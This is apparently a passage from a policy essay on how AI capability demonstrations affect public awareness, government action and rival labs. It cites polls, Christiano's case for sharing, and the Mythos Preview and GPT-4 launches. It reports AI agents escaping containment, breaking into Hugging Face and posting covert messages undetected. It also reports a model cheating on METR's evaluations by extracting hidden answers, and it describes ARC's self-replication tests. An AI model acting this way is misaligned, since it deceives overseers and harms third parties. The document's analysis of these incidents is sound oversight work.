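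These models also leave out what makes winning valuable. A demonstration that reveals demand, as ChatGPT did, makes losing worse. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the nearest equivalent is a higher e. If the lead stays at 0.4 and e rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though nobody's capability or knowledge of how to build AI has changed.

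## What do the public and governments gain from seeing new capabilities?

The main gain is time to prepare. A government that learns about a dangerous capability two years before it arrives can write rules and protect computer systems that it would have to leave exposed with only two months' notice. It is less clear how much extra time a demonstration provides, or whether anyone uses it. Americans became much more worried about AI in the months after ChatGPT's launch, and they have stayed worried. But in 2026 members of Congress made their firmest demands after AI agents broke into other companies' computers, which no laboratory had intended as a demonstration.

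### Public concern before and after ChatGPT

Since 2021, pollsters have asked American adults every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the answers in percent:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
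|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* dates the first of these to December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, when most Americans had not tried it. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) reports that Pew next surveyed 11,201 adults between July 31 and August 6, 2023. By then ChatGPT was famous, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Microsoft and Google had launched chatbots. The poll can't separate the effects of these launches from one another, or distinguish the effect of what people saw the systems do from that of what they heard in the news.

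The Pew Research Center's most recent survey covered 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, and Pew's margin is probably somewhat larger, so the small changes since 2023 are weak evidence of a real shift.

This is decent evidence against the idea that alarm over a demonstration soon wears off. But concern hasn't grown since 2023 either, although AI systems have improved greatly, and it didn't visibly change after R1, Gemini 3 or Mythos Preview. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI by June 2025, so a new launch could hardly introduce many people to the subject. It could still teach them what the newest systems can do, but Pew's yearly question doesn't measure that, since someone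 can worry about fake videos or losing a job without knowing anything about the latest models.

The Sentience Institute's survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) covers a narrower subject, mainly whether AI systems could have minds and deserve moral concern. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) used one nationally representative wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared answers from before and after ChatGPT and identified nine of 93 comparisons as statistically significant. If they used the usual 5% threshold and didn't correct for the number of tests, chance would produce about five. ChatGPT may therefore have changed how worried people felt about AI much more than their other opinions about it.

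### What governments responded to

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's launch. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the same time. This timing fits the view that demonstrations prompt governments to act.

The European Union's AI Act is a reason for caution about crediting public demonstrations with new regulation. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and member states agreed on a draft that covered general-purpose AI on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. They must have negotiated those provisions before the launch, so ChatGPT didn't put general-purpose AI on the agenda. It could have influenced the stricter rules that came later, and GPT-3, public since 2020, could have influenced the first draft.

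At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, governments set up a network of AI safety institutes to share information about capability tests, and 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Open Philanthropy points out that policies like these depend on accurate tests, because they require action once a model reaches some threshold. Governments had in effect promised to act on the capabilities they observed, which gave them more reason to want accurate information about those capabilities.

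Visible capabilities still attracted official attention in 2026. On June 4, a House subcommittee held a hearing on how frontier models were changing cybersecurity (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the members that rapidly advancing capabilities had made it increasingly important to understand the effect on critical infrastructure (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The hearing came two months after Anthropic described Mythos Preview and a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't have prompted it.

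After the break-in, lawmakers went further than holding hearings, which don't commit anyone to act. The Office of Representative Lieu argued for a "kill switch" law partly on the grounds that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal gave OpenAI 15 days to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorized. Fortune (2026) called for a regulator with the power to investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence.

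Capabilities and incidents overlap, because a break-in by a model also proves that the model can break in. But a break-in persuades people in a way that a test score doesn't, because there is a victim and somebody to blame.

Blumenthal's questions also suggest that the public learned about the problem late. His letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) cites a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". If OpenAI had disclosed those incidents when they happened, lawmakers might have asked their questions before the Hugging Face attack. But even publicly visible evidence can go unnoticed. According to the same letter, OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks.

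### What outside researchers can test

When a company releases a model, safety researchers can study it without asking permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of frontier models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer and three without any company involvement. Those three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, both of which publish weights. METR published its report on R1 too late to affect the launch, 44 days after DeepSeek released the model, but DeepSeek had no say in its contents.

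Evaluators who partner with a developer get better access but have less freedom over what they publish. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it let METR read the model's raw chain of thought and told METR about incidents inside the company. In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval for its report. METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, so METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

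Even with this access, METR couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes about half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures reliable. A government that wanted to know how capable the model was would have faced an uncertainty of more than a factor of 20.

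METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such open cheating, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. If a later model misbehaves much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says it can't settle this by testing a model before release, because an answer would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

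### Christiano's argument for sharing

Paul Christiano has made perhaps the most detailed case that knowledge of AI capabilities is worth some acceleration. In July 2023 he posted *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the request of ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR. He wanted the group to publish its tests, the results, and frank descriptions of what models did well and badly. He wasn't neutral, since he had helped start the group, but he gave reasons that a skeptic can check.

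He argued that developers who underestimate their own models will take too few precautions. They might protect a model poorly against theft because they don't realize how much harm a thief could do with it, or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. He thought governments would respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities unless there were "major warning shots". He guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

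Christiano accepted that the same information would attract investment, but he thought the people advancing AI would learn the least from it because they already used the models every day. Many of them were also spending about as fast as the supply of chips and trained researchers allowed, so more enthusiasm would add little. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

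Part of Christiano's reasoning applies the overhang argument, which he had already made about RLHF, to language-model agents. These systems let a language model carry out a task in many steps. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day now, progress would slow by half a day later. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. On those figures the trade breaks even, since the later half day is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 early day. For policy, he thought a late day was worth more than two early ones, which would make the trade a good one. But he considered any later slowdown from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. If progress slows by only 0.2 days, a late day has to be worth five early ones for the trade to break even.

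Early work on agents could also teach companies how to build much better ones as soon as stronger models arrive, so acceleration now would lead to more acceleration later. Christiano thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite of this momentum argument, though he admitted the matter wasn't straightforward.

Published scores also give laboratories something to compete over. A model with a longer time horizon on METR's tests can complete software and research tasks that would take a person longer. A laboratory that wants the top score therefore has to improve an ability close to the one that people worried about runaway AI progress fear most. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing how many models completed each task instead of ranking the models, but governments would then know less about each company.

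Christiano's optimism about agents has held up less well than the rest of the post. He wrote that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking (getting a good score without doing what the developer wanted). METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. This weakens his claim that faster progress on agents may be good for safety. It weakens his main estimate less, because he said the five-to-ten ratio held even without focusing on agents.

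Christiano was also writing about test results and descriptions of existing models, so his ratio shouldn't be applied to a product launch. The launch of ChatGPT showed every technology company that language models had a huge market, but the public learned little from it about the models' limits. A careful test report can give officials more useful information than a launch does, while creating much less excitement.

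### How much notice a demonstration buys

To use invented dates, suppose a laboratory has an early version of a dangerous capability in month 12. If it keeps this secret, the public learns in month 30, perhaps through a leak, that the full capability is coming. The full capability arrives in month 36, so the public has 6 months to prepare.

If the laboratory shows the early version in month 12, rivals hurry and the full capability arrives in month 32. That is 4 months earlier than if the laboratory had stayed silent, but the public has 20 months' notice instead of 6. To reduce the notice to 6 months, rivals would have to bring the full capability forward to month 18, so that it arrived 6 months after the early version instead of 24. The better-documented cases of acceleration since 2022 involve weeks or a few months.

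The extra 14 months help only if somebody uses them to prepare. Suppose a country needs 15 months to secure its hospitals and power grid. If it starts right after the demonstration, it finishes in month 27, five months before the danger arrives. Under secrecy, it starts in month 30 and finishes in month 45, nine months too late. But if officials see the demonstration and do nothing until an incident in month 26, they finish in month 41. The country is then exposed for nine months, as it would have been under secrecy, and the danger begins four months sooner.

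Researchers working on general safety problems don't need to know about this capability, and the demonstration also makes them lose 4 months whatever officials do. If the country uses all of its notice, it gains 14 months of preparation. The demonstration is then still worthwhile unless a month of the researchers' work is worth more than 3.5 months of that preparation (14 ÷ 4).

The result also depends on how long the secret would have lasted. If it would have leaked by month 16, the public would have had 20 months' notice anyway, without the acceleration.

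In practice, governments may get much less than 20 months. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. After a company demonstrates a dangerous skill in a closed model, it may therefore take only about four months before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Epoch's figure is an average over many abilities, so a particular skill could spread faster or more slowly. Four months is enough time to fix some software, as defenders have done using Mythos Preview, but very little time to pass a law.

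### Gradual release and hidden progress

OpenAI has long argued for releasing gradually better systems, so that people and institutions can adjust to each one and problems appear while the stakes are still fairly low. By Epoch's measure, the best models have improved by about 15 points a year. At that pace, annual releases from a laboratory would surprise the public with 15-point jumps, while releases every two months would bring jumps of 2.5 points.

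Frequent releases don't prevent surprise entirely. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster who works at METR describes predictions about software engineering made on January 14 for the whole of 2026. The following month, they already looked "much too conservative". The forecaster had been badly wrong despite having some of the best measurements available, but could also use those measurements to find the mistake ten months before the year ended.

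The case for gradual release also assumes that the public sees something close to the best existing system, but laboratories don't always release their best systems. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), employees used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it.

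Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this in a report when it had nothing to sell. But the report covered only the period up to July 15, and Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. If employees had started using another model on July 16, the public might not have read about it until four to seven months later.

Customers can't necessarily tell from a company's products how capable its unreleased models are. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep their strongest models private and use them to train cheaper ones for sale, partly because rivals could train on a strong model's answers. Public releases would then continue at a reassuringly steady pace while the gap between released and unreleased models grew.

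Regulators are in a similar position. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which officials need information about internal systems to oversee them but can get it only through oversight. Another gap it describes is the blurry line between research, which some rules exempt, and everyday use inside a company.

Even if AI companies released every model, outsiders still wouldn't know how the companies use them internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that outsiders need to know how a laboratory uses AI for privileged tasks, even when the model is also on sale. A company might let the model behind its chatbot change the company's security software, and customers would see only the chatbot. METR has proposed that developers help outsiders investigate such matters, including whether internal agents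 could do serious harm without being caught and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, neither of which a product launch would show.

### Who secrecy keeps in the dark

Competitors are much better than the public at working out what a laboratory has done. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes a recurring cycle in which one laboratory deploys an advance and others identify the important parts, reverse-engineer them and catch up. The response to o1 followed this pattern. Although OpenAI hid its method, DeepSeek matched o1-preview on mathematics within ten weeks. Most voters and legislators had no way to judge what had changed.

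This is a good argument against hiding the nature of a product that is already on sale. It is weaker for a model that never leaves the company, because SemiAnalysis's cycle begins with deployment. Rivals may still hear rumors or hire people who have seen the model, but they can't study its answers. Complete secrecy probably slows them down, but it also leaves the public knowing almost nothing about the model.

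In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that companies tell the public about important capabilities sooner after noticing them. Earlier disclosure would help people prepare, but it could also show rivals which research to pursue and help them raise money for it. A company could help rivals less by describing what its model can do and leaving out its training methods, which few governments need to know.

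### Demonstrations as advertising

Demonstrations can give the public a distorted picture of what a model can do, because companies choose what to show and usually want to attract customers or investors. They can select the best answers and leave out the failures. They may also have reason to make a model look dangerous, since a warning that it is too powerful to release is flattering to its developers. At other times they might play down a capability to avoid regulation.

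The public and governments can rely less on a company's claims when outsiders can repeat its tests. METR didn't have to trust DeepSeek's description of R1, because it could run the model itself. But the published weights that made this possible were also what made R1 so useful to competitors, so the most trustworthy demonstrations may cause some of the most acceleration. Reports of internal incidents are probably an exception. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing escape by its own AI agents, and knowing about one would help lawmakers much more than it would help a rival build a better model.

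## Can a lab limit the reaction by delaying, restricting or playing down a release?

A lab can delay its rivals' reaction by keeping a model completely secret, for as long as the secret lasts. Milder measures do much less, because a quiet launch still attracts attention when users spread the news, and a restricted release still proves to every competitor that the model works. Labs have also designed most restrictions to keep a capability away from criminals rather than from competitors.

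| Measure | What rivals can't get | What they can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Delay without an announcement | Proof that the model works | Rumors from staff, investors and testers |
| Quiet launch | Some of the publicity that alarms their managers | Anything they can find out by using the product |
| Announcement with access for selected users | The model's answers, unless they are among those users | That the capability exists, and how it scores on tests |
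| Public launch with some functions blocked | Answers on the blocked subjects | Almost everything else |
| Disclosure only to governments or evaluators | Test results and internal details | Whatever those people publish or let slip |

### Anthropic's delay in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and didn't release it for most of a year. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It also tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It used Claude for safety research and began offering it to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By then ChatGPT was already famous. Claude launched publicly on March 14, 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

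The idea behind waiting is that rivals learn little from a launch if they have already seen something similar. In a hypothetical example, a lab finishes a model in month 0, and a rival working without any hints would match it in month 12. If the rival sees a demonstration, it needs only eight months from then. A launch in month 0 lets the rival finish in month 8, four months early, while a launch in month 2 lets it finish in month 10, two months early. A launch in month 4 or later doesn't speed the rival up.

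But if a third company shows a similar model in month 1, the rival finishes in month 9 whatever the first lab does. If the first lab keeps waiting, it loses customers without slowing the rival down. Anthropic was in roughly this position after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A leak has the same effect as a demonstration on anyone who hears and believes it. If the four people who spoke to Reuters are right, a rumor about Anthropic's chatbot was enough to make OpenAI rush out ChatGPT, so Anthropic's delay did not prevent a reaction from the competitor that mattered most. Still, a rumor inside one company has much less effect than a product with millions of users, and the decision to launch was OpenAI's. If Anthropic had put Claude on sale in the summer of 2022, the chatbot boom might have started a few months earlier, or it might not have, since few people had heard of Anthropic.

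### Praise for the delay

Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, held up Anthropic's delay as a good example in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). One of them, Helen Toner, was on OpenAI's board at the time. They were interested in costly signals, which are statements or actions that cost the sender something if it fails to follow through. Anyone can claim to care about safety, so a claim is more believable when it comes with a price. They described four kinds:

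- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are ones the sender accepts from the start, such as building a large testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with a promise to keep letting others verify how an AI system works.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may earn them back. Investing in models that are easier to understand is an example.

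Toner and her co-authors counted Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company gave up future revenue that it couldn't recover. They contrasted the delay with OpenAI's frank published account of GPT-4's risks. That account impressed researchers, but ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it as a sign of OpenAI's caution. Competitors had sped up or bypassed safety reviews in response to ChatGPT, and Google had created a fast-track "green lane" for approving products.

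Anthropic did give something up by delaying, but for most of 2022 few outsiders knew it had a model to hold back, so the delay couldn't serve as a signal to them. Anthropic couldn't have advertised its restraint at the time without revealing to OpenAI and Google that it had a chatbot good enough to be worth withholding. The delay became a useful signal only when Anthropic described it later, after ChatGPT had already set off the reaction Anthropic wanted to avoid.

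### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some people thought Anthropic had committed to more than one delay. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, left talks with Amodei believing the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, had the same impression. As he understood it, Anthropic would train leading models for safety research but sell only weaker ones, and would wait for somebody else to release a better model before catching up. A commenter on the forum thread *Anthropic’s Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, "but not at the actual front".

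In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Critics called this a broken promise. Some employees replied that the company had never explicitly committed to staying behind the leaders, and that doing so had just been its working strategy for a while.

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic described one past decision and a general aim, but didn't make such a promise. It also warned that careful labs would do less useful research if they fell far behind. But several people separately formed the same impression, so Amodei probably said something close to it, and an investor is entitled to be annoyed.

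The lack of a written commitment matters more for limiting a race than whether Amodei broke his word, because OpenAI and Google couldn't slow down in response to a policy they had never seen. The policy would also have been hard to keep while raising billions of dollars, because the company would in effect be telling investors that it would always let a competitor sell the better product first.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

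The term "acceleration risk" comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which the company published with the model in March 2023. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. (Another version of the card has eight months.)

OpenAI also tried to predict how much acceleration the GPT-4 launch would cause. It recruited forecasters based on their track records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as a different date, different publicity or a different way of selling the model, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

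OpenAI launched without the extra six months. The card omits the reason, the number of forecasters, the indicators they used and the size of the effects they expected. The published summary would fit a forecast that the delay would reduce acceleration by 2% or by half. Readers therefore can't judge whether OpenAI ignored an important warning or reasonably decided that a small benefit wasn't worth waiting six months for.

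Nobody can check the forecasts about a September launch, which never happened, but outsiders could easily check forecasts about the launch OpenAI chose. If the forecasters gave a 40% chance that Google would match GPT-4 within a year, for example, outsiders could have compared that with events in March 2024. Publishing such forecasts would at least show whether the method works. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

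There are reasons to think a further delay to GPT-4 would have achieved less in March 2023 than a year earlier. Google had already reassigned staff because of ChatGPT and announced Bard. Microsoft had been running GPT-4 in its new Bing search engine since February, although it didn't confirm this until GPT-4's launch. To hide the model until September, OpenAI would have had to persuade Microsoft, its largest investor, to withdraw a product it had just introduced.

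### Why quiet launches don't stay quiet

The forecasters also suggested playing down the release, but OpenAI said it had learned from recent launches that this may have little effect, especially with "novel accessible capabilities". It didn't name the launches, but it was almost certainly thinking of ChatGPT, which it had released as a research preview with very little publicity.

Playing down a release limits the reaction when people depend on the company to tell them that the product matters. ChatGPT's users publicized it themselves, which the few developers working with GPT-3.5 hadn't done. Making a product awkward to use would probably keep a launch quieter than writing a modest blog post, but few companies want to do that.

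OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect relations between countries, and concluded that it would most likely do so by increasing demand for competing products abroad. People who hear about a new kind of AI but can't get it, or don't trust a foreign supplier, may turn to a local company. OpenAI listed other factors that could accelerate AI development, including government innovation policy, informal alliances between states, knowledge that scientists pass to each other in person, and existing export controls.

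This complicates the case for restricting access. A lab that announces a powerful model and then turns most customers away creates unmet demand, which its competitors will notice.

### Announcing a model and withholding it

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It described the model in February and released it in four sizes, the largest in November. In August, three months before that final release, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own version of the largest model. They had worked from published research and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

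Today's best models cost far too much for two graduates to copy. Only other large developers can replicate one quickly, and they are also the most likely to act on the announcement.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long and wanted to give the people who maintain important software a head start.

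Eleven organizations joined Project Glasswing as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at the price it set for later use. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers would otherwise have had to handle a large number of bug reports on their own.

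Anthropic published a lot about a model it wasn't selling. Besides the long system card, it released test scores and technical accounts of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its description of the flaw. The code doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the full text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the description by April.

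### What defenders got

Anthropic gave three examples of flaws Mythos Preview had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The third was a set of flaws in the Linux kernel, which the model combined so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the computer. Developers had fixed all of these by the day of the announcement.

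The head start had some value, because it let defenders fix flaws that attackers could have found. Anthropic is the only source for the larger claim of thousands of serious flaws. After a model finds a flaw, someone still has to repair it, and then millions of people have to install the repair. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI capabilities would probably advance a lot within months.

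The announcement also helped attackers a little, because it showed criminals and hostile governments, as well as competitors, that a good enough model could find the many flaws in ordinary software. Attackers still needed such a model, so the warning probably helped defenders more. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, sided with Anthropic despite having to rely largely on its claims.

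### What the restriction hid from rivals

The companies with the most software to defend often also have the most to gain from studying a rival's model. Google, one of the launch partners, is one of Anthropic's closest competitors in AI, but it also makes the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, so a project to secure the world's software could hardly exclude it. Microsoft, another partner, builds its own models and has invested heavily in OpenAI.

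Google's security engineers may have kept what they learned from the researchers who train Gemini, and Anthropic could have required this. But the researchers didn't need much from the engineers, because the public test scores already showed how far ahead Mythos Preview was. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026), it beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 17 points on CyberGym, a test of how well a model handles software flaws. The same article mentions leaked materials that pointed to the model two weeks before the announcement. By then, some partners had probably started using it.

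The restriction did keep competitors outside the project, such as DeepSeek, from training on the model's answers. It also hid how many ordinary customers would have paid for the model.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. It had finished pre-training the model in March, so the announcement could at most have affected the launch date. Brin's reported speech to Google employees that April is a better sign of a reaction, and it suggests that withholding Mythos Preview didn't keep rivals from feeling pressure.

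Governments reacted too, though less visibly at first. Anthropic discussed the model's hacking abilities with American officials before it told the public. Later in the year, the federal government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. Officials might have asked for this anyway, but Anthropic had shown that a company could launch a model this way and keep its customers. OpenAI's definition of acceleration risk includes the spread of bad norms between labs, but here a fairly good norm, releasing a model to a small group first, may have spread.

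### Does withholding a model make it more exciting?

Anthropic soon started selling the capability more widely. Two months after the announcement, the AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "tacked some guardrails on" and put Mythos on sale to anyone who could pay. He noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply in the meantime. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or making its products sound dangerously good. By June, Anthropic was worth $965 billion and had filed to go public.

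Marcus has a point about the speed, since two months is very little time to secure the world's software. But the wider sale didn't contradict what Anthropic had announced. In April it had said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had better safeguards, which it would try first on a less dangerous model. The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were also real, and Anthropic could have been sincerely worried even if its warnings also raised its valuation.

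Anthropic's motive hardly matters to competitors. A rival's investors see a company that is worth far more after announcing a model it won't sell, and they may push for something equally impressive. If withholding a model attracts more attention than selling it would have, the restriction could increase the pressure on rivals while reducing the danger from hackers. There isn't good evidence on whether this happened with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing quickly and would have impressed investors regardless.

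### Blocking one function

In September 2026 OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, selling the model but having it refuse advanced hacking requests, and limiting its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic has moved toward a similar arrangement. On October 6 it expanded its program for security professionals to three levels of access, with weaker filters for those who qualify, and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of those levels. The program covers Claude Mythos 5.1 as well as Anthropic's ordinary commercial models.

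Blocking a function such as hacking makes sense as a defense against misuse, because most customers never need it, but the block conceals almost nothing from other labs. They can still buy the product, measure its general ability, watch how customers respond and study its answers on every subject that isn't blocked. They can also read the developer's published scores on hacking.

Blocking a dangerous ability may also bring launches forward, because it gives a lab one less reason to wait. A lab that can't separate the ability from the rest of a model has to hold back the whole model, as Anthropic did that April. OpenAI began selling Astra less than a month after announcing that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability. Customers benefited, and so did safety if the filters held, but rivals saw the new model sooner than they would have under a restriction like the one on Mythos.

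### Telling only governments or evaluators

A lab can also show a new capability only to a few trusted outsiders. OpenAI did this before launching GPT-4, when it gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) access to early versions. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire money or other resources without help. It connected the model to a program that let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as writing a phishing message to a particular person. ARC concluded from these preliminary tests that the model was ineffective at spreading by itself.

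Competitors learned nothing from this work until OpenAI described it at launch. But ARC's conclusion was limited by its access to the model. ARC couldn't train the model further for the task and never saw the final version, which had improved in ways that mattered for these tests. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require both the further training and access to the final version.

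More recently, Anthropic let METR examine its February 2026 report on the risk that AI could automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, Anthropic shared five passages that it had removed from the public version. It also gave METR a private document that included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and details of a survey of Anthropic employees. Competitors would want to know how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. METR could check Anthropic's claim about this and publish its opinion without revealing the evidence.

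This kind of disclosure is easier to keep secret when fewer organizations know about it. Suppose each organization that knows about a model has a 2% chance of leaking the news each month, independently of the others. With 50 organizations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing, the chance of at least one leak in a month is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With two organizations, it is about 4%. The lab's own employees can also leak the news, and there are far more of them than there are organizations in either case.

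Officials can act on the information in ways evaluators can't, such as by warning hospitals or ordering a company to improve its security. They may also decide to speed up AI development. Anthropic wrote in its Glasswing announcement that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". An official who accepts this could respond to a private briefing by helping American labs build faster. If news of the briefing reached Beijing, Chinese officials might do the same for Chinese labs.

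Private disclosure also deprives the public of the notice a demonstration gives. A lab could reduce this problem by treating its test results as Anthropic treated its unfixed security flaws. The lab would publish a hash of the results on the day it got them and the results themselves after an agreed delay, perhaps six months. Rivals would learn nothing from the hash. The public would still have to wait, but it could later verify what the lab had known and when. The lab would also find it harder to withhold a dangerous result until a convenient moment.
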